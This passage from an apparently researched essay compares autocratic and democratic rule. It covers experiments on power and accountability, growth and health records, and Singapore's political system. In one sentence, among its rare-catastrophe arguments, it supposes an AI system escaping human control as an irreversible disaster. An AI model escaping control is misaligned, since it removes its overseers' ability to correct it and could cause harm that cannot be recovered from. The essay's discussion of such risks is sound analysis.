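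Several well-known findings about power have failed to replicate. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010 that holding an expansive posture for a few minutes raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried this with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed neither effect. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), a project at 20 universities and online, did not reproduce a finding that power makes people worse at seeing others' points of view. Minah Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated two roadside studies in which drivers of expensive cars had cut off pedestrians and other cars more often, and found no such pattern. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is also weak evidence, because Thibault Le Texier (2019) showed from the archives that the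 experimenters had coached the guards.

Bendahan and colleagues cite the original perspective-taking and driving research to explain why power corrupts. Their own results don't depend on that research, because they come from observing what leaders did with real money, but the psychological explanation is now less certain than the behaviour.

### Having to explain, and being chosen by lot

Accountability seems to restrain powerful leaders, who need restraint most. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) found that powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they were accountable for their actions, and that accountability made less difference to leaders with little power.

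The kind of accountability a leader faces also matters. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied financial investment, where a manager can take risks whose losses fall on someone else. They distinguished accountability for results from accountability for the procedure behind a decision. A manager who answers only for results can gamble a client's savings and be praised if the gamble succeeds, while one who has to explain the procedure will look reckless even then. They found that procedural accountability reduced self-serving decisions and curbed the harmful effects of power.

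This distinction matters for rare catastrophes. Suppose a leader releases a dangerous AI system with a 5% chance of disaster. If no disaster follows, anyone judging by results will approve of the decision, and if one does, there may be nobody left to hold him accountable. But the participants in these experiments answered to people they did not control. A ruler who appoints his own auditors, and can jail them, has much less reason to worry about what they think of his reasoning.

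Choosing leaders partly by lot might restrain them in another way, by reminding them that they were lucky. In the eighteenth century, the University of Basel chose professors by drawing lots among three qualified candidates, to stop powerful families from controlling appointments. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), tested the method on 864 students in Zurich, divided into groups of six. Each group's leader was either the member with the best score on a general-knowledge test or someone drawn by lot, from all six members or from the top three. The leader then divided a sum of money. The most selfish option gave the leader 150 points more than the default and reduced the five followers' combined total by 900.

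Leaders who greatly overestimated their own scores had a 42% chance of choosing selfishly if they had won the contest outright, but only a 10% chance if they had won a draw among the top three. The pattern reversed for leaders who underestimated themselves, with 15% choosing selfishly after the contest and 55% after the draw. Across all leaders, the selection method made no significant difference. Berger and colleagues set the underconfident leaders aside because their question is about hubris, but people choosing a government would have to live under both kinds of leader. The draw also produced somewhat less competent leaders, who answered about three and a half more questions correctly than their followers, compared with about seven more for contest winners. The experiment had 48 leaders for each method, which is enough to justify testing lotteries further but hardly enough to justify adopting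 them.

### Rules that people vote for

Even if a wise ruler imposed exactly the rule that voters would have chosen, people might obey it less than if they had voted for it. This is hard to test because groups that vote for a strict rule probably contain more cooperative people to begin with.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the two effects. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four, whose members played a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10, so defecting earned more whatever the other player did. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player who expected the other to cooperate would do better by cooperating too.

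A computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine, and told the students that it had made the choice. The experimenters knew how everyone had voted, so they could compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same fine, but whose fine had been chosen either by their group or by the computer. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round.

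| How the student had voted | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting because supporters of the fine, who cooperated more in both cases, made up 76% of the students in groups that voted it in but only 52% where the computer imposed it. The top row removes this difference and still shows a gap of 24 percentage points. Among opponents there was no gap at first, but one appeared for several rounds later, partly because opponents in the groups that voted for the fine met more cooperative partners.

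Dal Bó and colleagues also split the full 54.7-point difference in cooperation between groups that voted for the fine and groups that voted it down. About 4.3 points came from differences in who belonged to the groups, 36 from the fine itself and 14.4 from having chosen it. People also learn from a successful vote that others support the rule, so the experimenters ran new sessions with 148 students to test the effect of that knowledge. Some students learned that at least two members of their group had voted for a fine that the computer then imposed. Of the supporters who learned this, 62.5% cooperated, which suggests that knowing about others' support explains only about a fifth of the effect of voting.

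However, the computer was a poor stand-in for a guardian. It asked students for their opinions, then ignored them and chose at random, which might annoy anyone. People might cooperate more readily with a respected expert who explained the rule.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. *The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) confirmed the original result with a different statistical method but found no effect in a new experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023), a review of the field, lists about two dozen papers that found benefits from voting and about fifteen with mixed, absent or negative effects. Outvoted minorities sometimes cooperate less. Mild penalties for free riders worked better in Switzerland when people voted for them, but when other researchers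 repeated the experiment in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules. Markussen and Tyran think culture probably matters, though they note positive results in Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt. One experiment found a much stronger effect in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, which is a reason to doubt that the effect would hold in a whole country.

Elections don't reliably produce more generous leaders. In several of the experiments that Markussen and Tyran review, elected leaders were more generous than appointed ones. But in one of their own experiments, selfish candidates could imitate generous ones before the vote, and the elected leaders were no better than those the experimenters had appointed.

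Willing cooperation matters most where a government can't watch everyone. A rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous results, for example, depends heavily on engineers choosing to speak up. Obedient AI could give a government less reason to seek consent by making surveillance easier.

### How far the results apply to a secure ruler

Leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned $59 on average, and their power ended with the session. These conditions could make people behave worse or better than they would as secure rulers.

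Players in these games might look worse than a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would, because every selfish choice brings them money they want, while the ruler would already have more than he could spend. A student with fifteen decisions to make is also closer to Olson's roving bandit than to his stationary one. And someone who takes a few dollars from a stranger who will go home unharmed might never consider leaving a province to starve, which is a much greater wrong.

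The leaders in these experiments might look better than real rulers because the experimenters set firm limits. No leader could hurt a follower, silence a critic or refuse to give up the position, and none had spent twenty years among flatterers. The experimenters also assigned power at random, whereas real rulers have often fought for it. Selfish choices increased over fifteen decisions, but that increase might level off quickly or continue for decades. Both Herd's claim that secure power improves character and the claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely therefore remain untested. The experiments support the more limited conclusion that many ordinary people will take more than they think is fair when they gain from it and nobody can stop them.

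### Public support for experts and strong leaders

Many people like the idea of expert rule. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 30,000 people in 24 countries about systems of government in 2023. In the median country, 58% thought it would be good for experts, not elected officials, to make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. The median was 49% in a 2017 survey of 38 countries, though that survey covered a different set of countries. In 2023, only 26% favoured a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts, and 15% favoured military rule.

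This is weaker support for guardianship than it seems. In the same survey, a median of 77% approved of representative democracy. In a country that matched both medians, at least 35% of people must have approved of both systems (77 + 58 − 100). Some of them may have had something like an independent central bank in mind. Pew did not ask whether the public should be able to dismiss the experts, which would distinguish delegation from guardianship. The low support for a leader free of parliament and the courts suggests that most people want to keep some checks.

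Trust in AI regulation also depends on who regulates. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries, found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. If one of the two leading AI powers governed AI for everyone, it would start without the confidence of most people in most of these countries. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on surveys from August to October 2024, found that 62% of American adults and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Majorities of both groups also doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly, so their distrust of government does not imply that they want industry leaders to govern AI instead.

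People can approve of a government's policies without consenting to its permanent rule. They consent only if they have a real chance to refuse and, if the government lasts, to change their minds later. Trust in government can be high where the ruling party never loses elections, as in Singapore, but a trust survey doesn't show what people would do if they wanted a different government.

Approval is hard to measure in a repressive state. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) surveyed Chinese citizens about their support for the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90% said they supported it. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which one group sees several harmless statements and another sees the same list plus a sensitive one. People say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single item. For example, if the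 groups agree with an average of 2.0 and 2.6 statements, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one. Measured this way, support for the party fell to between 50% and 70%. The researchers consider that an upper bound, because some people may still have been afraid to answer truthfully.

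## Statistical comparisons of autocracies and democracies

Researchers can study whether a government made its citizens richer or kept them alive without asking what they think of it. They can compare several hundred governments whose rulers held real power for years, which no experiment can offer. But countries weren't assigned to autocracy at random, so differences in their records may have other causes. A war may leave a country both autocratic and poor, or a country may grow fast under a dictator because it has just found oil.

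### The spread of growth records

Besley and Kudamatsu looked for successful autocracies among 313 regimes, mostly since 1950. They defined a regime as an unbroken period in which a country's institutions keep the same ratings in Polity, a data set that scores countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). They counted regimes with scores of zero or below as autocratic and left out any that lasted less than five years. From these regimes' growth records, they observed that autocracies include more of both the best and the worst performers.

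Besley and Kudamatsu called an autocracy economically successful if its income per person grew faster than in 80% of all regimes. Of the 177 autocracies they analyzed, 35 passed, including China after 1976, South Korea, Taiwan and Franco's Spain. That is about 20%, the same share as among all regimes by definition, so an autocracy was no more likely than a democracy to reach the top fifth. Autocracies are overrepresented only at still higher growth rates, and the five that grew fastest are poor models to follow. Equatorial Guinea and Gabon had oil. Rwanda, Belarus and Liberia were recovering from a genocide, the Soviet collapse and a civil war, respectively, and Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, was later sentenced to 50 years for war crimes.

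To remove some of this luck, Besley and Kudamatsu applied three checks:

1. They subtracted the country's own average growth rate, in case it would have grown quickly under any regime.
2. They subtracted the average growth of regimes that started out about equally rich, because poor countries can grow fast by catching up.
3. They discounted a regime that lasted less than ten years and followed three years of falling income, since it might only have been rebuilding.

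Twenty-one of the 35 passed every check that applied to them. Singapore failed the first check, although its income per person grew by 4.8% a year from 1965 to 2004. It passed the second, and the third didn't apply to such a long-lived regime. The failure is weak evidence against Singapore because the same regime governed for nearly all the years with data, so subtracting the country's average removed most of the regime's own achievement.

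The list is also relevant to Drago and Laine's comparison of AI with oil. Among oil-exporting autocracies, those that ruled while oil prices were high were less likely to be classed as successful. But this link disappeared when Besley and Kudamatsu analysed growth rates instead of whether a regime was on the list.

### What happens after a country becomes democratic

In 2007 Besley and Kudamatsu called the evidence that democracy promotes prosperity "neither strong nor robust". One reason was that countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, so researchers who compare income just before and just after the change might blame democracy for a slump that began before it, or credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

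*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) adjusts for how each country's GDP moved in earlier years. In effect, it compares countries that became democratic after a slump with countries that had a similar slump and stayed autocratic. It also adjusts for each country's permanent characteristics, such as its geography. It finds that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% in the long run.

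A small yearly effect can add up to a 20% gain in income. Suppose democracy adds 0.8% to income every year, and 96% of any gain carries over to the next year. The total gain approaches 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 20%, and half of it arrives within about 17 years.

Acemoglu and colleagues obtained similar results in two other ways. In one, they gave more weight to autocracies whose recent economic history resembled that of the new democracies. In the other, they used the regional waves in which democracy spreads, as it did through Latin America in the 1980s. In a wave, a country's change depends partly on its neighbours and not only on its own economy. This method works only if the wave doesn't affect the economy in some other way. The collapse of Soviet power, for example, brought both elections and the end of central planning to Eastern Europe. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracy helps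 the economy through more investment and schooling, economic reform, better public services and less unrest, and they found little sign that it holds poor countries back.

Eberhardt made the main challenge in a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. He showed that dropping a few deliberately chosen observations changes the results a good deal. When he then let the effect of democracy differ between countries and accounted for shocks that hit many countries together, the long-run effect was still positive but only about half as large.

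Even the full 20% is small compared with the differences among autocracies. Income per person grew by that much in three years under South Korea's military government of the 1980s, while in Zaire it more than halved under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled from 1965 to 1997. A defender of elite rule can therefore accept the average and still argue that we should choose the right autocrat.

### Whether the ruler deserves the credit

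To choose a ruler well, we would need to know that rulers affect growth and which of them raise it. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) examines leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. Unlike coups, which often follow economic crises, such deaths can come at any time, so a lasting change in growth after them probably reflects the change of leader. Growth did change, most clearly in autocracies where the leader faced few constraints. This shows that autocrats affect growth, but an effect of this kind could come entirely from terrible leaders being replaced by ordinary ones.

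Identifying which individual leaders were good is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) treats a country's growth in any year as the sum of the leader's effect, lasting features of the country, and luck. Leaders' effects typically differ by about 1.5 percentage points a year, while luck moves growth by about 5 points in a single year. Luck partly averages out over time, but over six years it still moves average annual growth by about 2 points (5 ÷ √6), more than the typical difference between leaders.

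The best estimate therefore gives the leader only part of the credit. Leaving aside differences between countries, the share for a leader who serves *T* years is 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 5²/*T*), which is 35% after six years and 73% after thirty. If a country outgrows its region by 4 points a year for six years, we should credit its leader with about 1.4 of those points. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew every leader's true effect, judging leaders by average growth produced a typical error of 3.2 points, compared with only 1.5 points from assuming that all leaders were equally good.

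They then estimated the effects of 646 real leaders who had served at least three years. Only 44 had an effect they could confidently distinguish from zero, 26 of them good and 18 bad. Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore until 1990, came eleventh, with an estimated 2.1 points a year. Easterly and Pennings compared each leader with the country's other leaders instead of with an average that included his own years, so they avoided the problem that counted against Singapore in Besley and Kudamatsu's first check. Deng Xiaoping did not make the list, because Chinese growth was erratic and also high under other leaders. They admit that the method gives too little credit to someone like Deng, who may have permanently changed his country.

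Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the sample, but 11 of the 26 good leaders (42%) and 5 of the 18 bad ones (28%). The top-ranked leader, Seretse Khama of Botswana, won contested elections, but Easterly and Pennings grouped him with leaders of autocracies and countries in transition because Botswana's average Polity score was too low for an established democracy. The published version, *Leader value added* (2025), measures uncertainty differently and reaches a similar conclusion, that leaders of non-democratic countries are not much more likely to stand out as good or bad.

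In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) studied 133 countries, with data going back to 1858. They sorted 1,268 leaders into fifths by economic growth during their time in office.

| Growth during the leader's time in office | Share of democratic leaders | Share of autocratic leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 14% | 27% |
| Second fifth | 19% | 21% |
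| Middle fifth | 23% | 17% |
| Fourth fifth | 23% | 17% |
| Fastest fifth | 21% | 18% |

Autocrats were about twice as likely as democratic leaders to be in the slowest fifth for growth and slightly less likely to be in the fastest. In their main test, Rizio and Skali counted the autocrats whose growth was so far above or below average that chance alone should put only 2.5% in each group. For 661 autocrats, that is about 17 per group, but they found about 22 with very high growth and 45 with very low growth. The 22 could be a coincidence, but 45 is too many. Growth was also no faster after the successful autocrats took power than before, so they seem to have inherited their high growth, whereas growth fell when the unsuccessful ones took power.

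This method has the weakness that Easterly and Pennings identified, because it credits or blames a leader for everything that happens while he rules, including wars that others start. Part of the asymmetry also follows from autocracies' lower average growth. If every autocracy grew 0.8 points more slowly, as these did on average, more autocrats would fall below any fixed threshold and fewer would rise above it. The results still fit poorly with Olson's expectation that autocrats with long horizons would take better care of the economy. Among the 189 who ruled for more than ten years, only about 4 had unusually high growth and 11 had unusually low growth. Some of these rulers may not have expected to last so long, but others, such as hereditary monarchs, surely did.

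### Exaggerated growth figures

All these studies depend on GDP figures that come largely from governments. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), showed that satellite images of lights at night can improve these figures where national accounts are poor, because people use more light as they produce and consume more. Night lights are also harder for a government to fake than reported output.

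Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time lights to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. If every government reported honestly, a given increase in light should come with about the same increase in reported GDP everywhere. In autocracies the reported increase is larger, and Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%. After twenty years of this, its economy would appear to have grown 2.9-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

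Autocracies might differ from democracies in other ways that affect lighting, such as having more heavy industry or less electricity in the countryside. Martinez tested such explanations in an earlier draft and found that they did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger when a government had more reason to lie: in years of low growth, before elections, and after the country became ineligible for some foreign aid. Officials who resist pressure to falsify figures may be punished severely. The Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research. Democracies sometimes overstate growth too. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues found that when democracies overstated it by 1%, voters' support for the government rose by about 0.5%.

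These findings weaken the evidence for successful autocrats. If a new democracy stops exaggerating its growth, the reported figures will understate the real improvement, so Acemoglu and colleagues may have underestimated the benefit of democracy. The autocrats with the best records may also have exaggerated some of their growth. If we divide the reported growth of all 35 of Besley and Kudamatsu's successes by 1.35, 13 of them, including Singapore, fall below the slowest rate on the original list. This correction is crude, because 35% is an average from the satellite era and many of these regimes ended earlier. It probably lowers Singapore's growth too much, because Singapore's trading partners also record its foreign trade.

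### Health, famine and epidemics

Life expectancy reflects what we would want from a government facing a catastrophe more closely than growth does. Besley and Kudamatsu compared each country's life expectancy with the norm for its income. Democracies did better on average, and autocracies again varied more. People in communist Cuba and Romania lived about 17 years longer than the norm, while people in Gabon, one of the five fastest growers, lived almost 27 years less. Singapore doesn't appear among the successes in health or primary schooling, though the norm is harder to beat at higher incomes. In Guinea, where life expectancy was about 15 years below the norm, President Sékou Touré denied that there was a cholera epidemic in 1973.

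Democracies' average advantage is less certain when researchers compare countries with their own past. Kudamatsu's study of sub-Saharan Africa in the 1990s provides better evidence. It compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation, so differences between families couldn't explain the result, and found that those born afterwards were less likely to die.

An average can leave out a disaster, as China's record shows. Besley and Kudamatsu class its regime of 1969 to 1976 as a success in health, using data that begin in 1970. Those data exclude the famine of 1959 to 1961 under the same party, which killed at least 15 million people and perhaps more than 30 million. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report hunger early and politicians fear the voters. Critics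 have found exceptions, such as deadly food shortages in Malawi in 2002, but none close to China's famine in scale.

Sen did not conclude that democracy protects people from every kind of death. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate meant 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's rate. Over eight years, those extra deaths equaled the number of people China lost in the famine. Voters seem to punish governments much more reliably for sudden, visible disasters than for failing to build clinics.

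Democracies also lose fewer people to natural disasters, according to Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005). When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, leaving about 138,000 people dead or missing, the ruling generals kept out most foreign aid workers for weeks and went ahead with a constitutional referendum. But Cuba, whose government has no more to fear from voters than Myanmar's generals had, evacuates people so efficiently before hurricanes that few die.

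Covid-19 tested many governments at once, and researchers could compare total deaths with the number expected in normal years. This comparison makes it harder to hide Covid deaths by recording another cause. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, against 5.4 million reported Covid deaths. Russia's estimate was more than three times its official toll. India's, at 4.7 million, was about ten times its official toll, though the Indian government disputed the estimate. Polity rated India a democracy, but the V-Dem Institute calls it an electoral autocracy, so the choice of data set determines whether India's deaths are counted under democracies or autocracies.

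China's handling of COVID-19 supports both sides. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. The government then contained it for almost three years, with very few deaths, through restrictions that most democracies would not have tolerated. It lifted the restrictions abruptly in December 2022, when many old people still lacked booster doses. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the next two months, while the government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Even so, China lost a smaller share of its people than the United States did. New Zealand, an island democracy, also kept the virus out for long periods, but it vaccinated most of its people before it opened up.

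### Autocracies with institutions and autocracies with strongmen

How an autocracy is organised may help predict how well it will perform. Commander and Estrin (2027), in *Modern Autocracy*, agree that authoritarian economies generally perform worse than democratic ones. They blame this partly on states that revolve around one leader, where political favours and cronyism weaken competition and innovation. Autocracies built around institutions can perform better because they can pursue strategic goals, including innovation. Commander and Estrin count innovation and "authoritarian AI" among the challenges facing autocracies, and they warn that even those built around institutions have major vulnerabilities.

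This fits the selectorate model, in which colleagues restrain a leader they can remove. Besley and Kudamatsu also found that autocracies with successful economies changed leaders more often. They found no such link for health or education, so the same institutions may not produce every kind of good government.

Institutions are not enough for growth either. Commander and Estrin's two main examples of institutional autocracy are China and Iran. In Besley and Kudamatsu's data, Iran's income per person grew by only 0.9% a year between 1982 and 1997, a period that included most of its war with Iraq. Of the two, only China is a leading AI power. It also has an enormous market and more engineers than most countries have graduates, so it is hard to tell from this one case how much its party institutions contribute to its innovation. And a state that is good at building AI quickly may not be good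 at preventing accidents with it, which sometimes requires stopping.

### From growth to rare, irreversible disasters

Even a careless ruler gets some feedback from annual growth figures, but rare disasters provide almost none. A government that ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year would have a 74% chance (0.99^30) of getting through thirty years without one. Its record would then look as clean as that of a government that ran no risk, and the growth studies could not distinguish the two. Its growth might even look better, because it would have spent nothing on precautions.

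Epidemics and famines are better evidence because they test whether leaders hear bad news and act on it. But governments have dealt with both for centuries, and survivors could rebuild afterwards. China's leaders abandoned the policies behind the famine and later presided over decades of growth, which improved the average. If an AI system escaped human control, or someone used one to release an engineered plague, there might be no such recovery.

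The wide spread among autocracies is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk than for economic growth. In growth, good years make up for bad ones: an economy that alternates between 6% growth and none ends up almost exactly where steady 3% growth would have taken it. Risk works differently because it can't fall below zero. Suppose that a mediocre government runs a 1% risk of catastrophe, a superb one 0.1%, and a dreadful one 10%. An even chance of getting the superb or the dreadful government carries a risk of just over 5%, about five times the mediocre government's, because even a perfect government could remove only one percentage point of risk, while the dreadful one adds nine.

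The gamble would be worth taking if we could reliably pick the superb government in advance. Even in hindsight, with growth figures for every year each leader ruled, Easterly and Pennings could confidently identify a good or bad effect for only 7% of leaders.

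## Singapore as the strongest case

Defenders of elite rule usually cite Singapore as their real-world example. The People's Action Party (PAP), led at first by Lee Kuan Yew, took office in 1959, six years before independence, and has won every general election since. Under the PAP, a crowded port with no oil and hardly any farmland overtook the United States in income per person. The party's leaders have also handed over power in an orderly way three times, in 1990, 2004 and 2024, although the 2004 successor was Lee's son. Dahl thought that self-appointed guardians had never found a satisfactory way to choose their successors, and Singapore is the best counterexample.

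### How the system works

The state looks for future leaders among school-leavers, and its Public Service Commission sends the best of them to leading universities, often abroad. In return, they work for the government for several years. The armed forces run a similar scheme. Able scholars rise quickly through the ministries. The PAP invites some of them, along with successful doctors, lawyers and bankers, to several interviews before it lets them stand for Parliament. Lawrence Wong, prime minister since May 2024, studied economics in America on a government scholarship and joined the civil service in 1997. He later ran the prime minister's private office and the energy regulator, and entered Parliament in 2011. This system is close to the political meritocracy that Bell recommends, except that Singapore's ministers also have to win a seat.

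A small group controls promotion to the top. According to Truitt (2023), in *How Singapore Sustains Its Market Autocracy*, the PAP's Central Executive Committee picks every party candidate, without primaries, and drops members of Parliament who underperform. In July 2023, 14 of the committee's 17 members also sat in the cabinet. Truitt's conclusion that these people have "mostly dictatorial power" goes too far, since voters have removed ministers from Parliament, but it does identify the selectorate, a few dozen colleagues who choose the prime minister and one another.

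Under a formula adopted in 2012, Singapore sets a new minister's pay at 60% of the median income of its 1,000 highest-earning citizens. This came to S$1.1 million a year, including bonuses, and the prime minister's pay was twice that, or about US$1.7 million. Truitt's figure of over US$4 million is much too high. The government argues that such high pay attracts able people and makes bribes less tempting.

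The Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau, which investigates ministers suspected of taking bribes, answers to the prime minister, so it would be useless against him if he could stop its inquiries. Since 1991, the constitution has let the bureau's director proceed without the prime minister's consent if the publicly elected president agrees. No prime minister has publicly tried to block an investigation, so nobody outside the government knows whether this safeguard would work.

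Public housing gives most families a stake in the system. Nearly four in five residents live in flats that the government's housing board built, and about 90% of households own their homes, usually on 99-year leases. Public housing also gives the PAP a way to reward its voters. Before the 1997 election, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong told voters that neighbourhoods supporting the party would get their flats upgraded first.

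Votes are counted honestly, but elections are unequal in almost every other way. Most members of Parliament run in teams, and the winning team takes every seat in its constituency. Ministers have sued opposition politicians for defamation, and Truitt cites a study in which courts awarded PAP litigants US$1.1 million on average and other litigants less than US$44,000. That 25-fold difference is hard to explain, even though some accusations against ministers may have been graver or more widely read. An undischarged bankrupt cannot sit in Parliament, so a large award can end a political career, as it did for the opposition leader J. B. Jeyaretnam in 2001. In February 2025 a court fined Pritam Singh, who leads the largest opposition party, for lying to a parliamentary committee. He kept his seat in the election that May, but Wong removed him as official Leader of the Opposition in January 2026.

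### The record

Organisations that rate governments classify Singapore differently. The V-Dem Institute has long classed it as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, rates it "partly free". Transparency International ranks countries by how corrupt experts and business people think their public sectors are, and Reporters Without Borders ranks them by press freedom.

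| Measure | Singapore |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | About US$90,000 (2024), up from about US$500 in 1965 |
| Life expectancy of residents | About 83 years (2024) |
| Transparency International | 3rd cleanest of 180 (2024 index) |
| Reporters Without Borders | 123rd of 180 (2025) |
| Freedom House | 48 out of 100 (2025) |
| General election of May 2025 | PAP won 65.6% of votes and 87 of 97 seats |

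The income figure overstates ordinary living standards because GDP includes the profits of foreign companies, and Singapore's households consume only about a third of it, roughly half the American share. Truitt estimates that the poorest tenth of workers still earn about as much as their American counterparts. But official figures on residents' incomes and health leave out foreigners on temporary passes, who make up about 1.9 million of the country's 6.1 million people. Many of them are low-paid builders and domestic workers. Singapore shares its wealth very well among its citizens but much less well across its whole population.

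### Sovereign funds as an incentive

A selfish elite with this much power could have looted the country. To explain why that didn't happen, Truitt starts with Olson's argument that voters in a democracy take less than a bandit would because they also pay the taxes. Truitt thinks Singapore's two large sovereign wealth funds, Temasek and GIC, which invest the state's money, put its rulers in a similar position.

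Suppose that a tariff on steel adds 100 million to the value of a steel company and takes 160 million off the value of the builders and shipyards that buy its steel. A minister who owns 10% of the steel company gains 10 million and will want the tariff. A fund that owns 10% of all these companies loses 6 million overall. If ministers' income depends on the fund, they will prefer fair competition to special favours, because such favours lose the fund more on its other holdings than they earn.

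Land works the same way, because the state owns about 90% of Singapore's land and leases most of it out, so policies that drive businesses away reduce the value of its own property. The benefits of managing land well can also take years to arrive, and leaders who choose their own successors can expect their group to still be there to receive them. Truitt adds that bad policy can't push tax revenue below zero, but it can cause a fund to lose money.

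The argument has some gaps. The fund's loss falls on the whole state, so a minister who accepted a 10 million bribe for the tariff would still gain far more than he lost. The incentive Truitt describes gives ministers as a group a reason to stop one another from taking favours, but they still need the corruption bureau to do it. The funds also depend less on Singapore than Truitt suggests. GIC invests abroad, and in 2025 only about a quarter of Temasek's exposure was to Singapore. The state owns the public land directly, not through GIC. A policy that ruined local firms would leave most of the two portfolios intact.

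Ministers' pay gives them a more direct incentive. Part of their bonus depends on economic growth, unemployment, and the real income growth of the median citizen and the poorest fifth. This rewards them for helping people the funds might ignore, though the ministers and their party approved the targets.

Malaysia shows that setting up a state investment fund achieves little by itself. Like Singapore, it has British legal traditions, and in 2009 its government set up a state investment company called 1MDB. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates stole about US$4.5 billion from it. Najib Razak, the prime minister, replaced the attorney-general in 2015 while investigators were looking into 1MDB. Prosecutors charged Najib only after he lost the 2018 election.

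Truitt admits that the funds give rulers no reason to protect civil liberties beyond what helps productivity, or to help small companies that aren't publicly traded. The funds also wouldn't work everywhere. Saudi Arabia has a huge sovereign fund, but most of its government's revenue comes from oil, whose price doesn't depend on how well the kingdom's courts treat businesses.

### How Singapore found and corrected its mistakes

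Capable governments also make mistakes, so it matters who notices them and who can insist on a change. Singapore's best-known errors came to light in quite different ways.

In the early 1970s the government urged couples to "stop at two" children. It charged higher hospital fees for later births, denied mothers paid leave for them and gave larger families lower priority for some services. Fertility fell below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman in the mid-1970s. Officials could see this in their own statistics, but they kept discouraging births for about twelve more years. In 1987, without being forced by outsiders, the government reversed course and began asking couples to have three or more children if they could afford it. By 2024 the fertility rate was 0.97. South Korea's is even lower, so the campaign probably hastened a decline that would have come anyway.

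In 1984 the government introduced a related policy that gave the children of mothers with university degrees priority in choosing schools, because Lee Kuan Yew worried that educated women were having too few children. Many voters found this insulting. The PAP's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in that December's election, and the government dropped the scheme in 1985.

The failure in 2020 was potentially deadlier. About 323,000 migrant workers lived in dormitories, often with a dozen or more men to a room. In March, while other countries were praising Singapore's handling of Covid-19, the charity Transient Workers Count Too warned publicly that the virus could spread quickly in the dormitories. By December, according to official figures, 47% of the residents had caught it. Few died, because most were young and the government organised mass testing and medical care. But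 the government also confined them, and for about two years most could go out freely only to work. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong later said that with hindsight he would have acted sooner on the dormitories. The government has since set higher standards for space and ventilation, with deadlines for older buildings as late as 2040. It took an outbreak to force this correction because the workers could not vote and risked their jobs if they complained.

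The government also promised that data from its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021 a PAP member of Parliament asked whether the police could use it. A junior minister answered that they could, under the ordinary law of criminal procedure, and it turned out they already had in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said he had not thought of that law when he gave the assurance. He had learned of the problem the previous October, after a member of the public raised it. After a public outcry, Parliament took less than a month to limit police use to seven kinds of serious crime, which still left the police with some of the access that ministers had said they would not have.

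The case against S. Iswaran, Singapore's transport minister, began in 2023, when corruption investigators working on another matter came across the passenger list of a private jet on which he had been a guest. The jet belonged to Ong Beng Seng, a property tycoon with government contracts for Singapore's Formula One race. In 2024 Iswaran pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and to accepting gifts worth about S$400,000 from people he dealt with officially. The judge sentenced him to twelve months in prison, roughly twice what prosecutors had asked for. High pay did not stop Iswaran from accepting the gifts, but the anti-corruption bureau pursued a senior member of the ruling party without waiting for an election.

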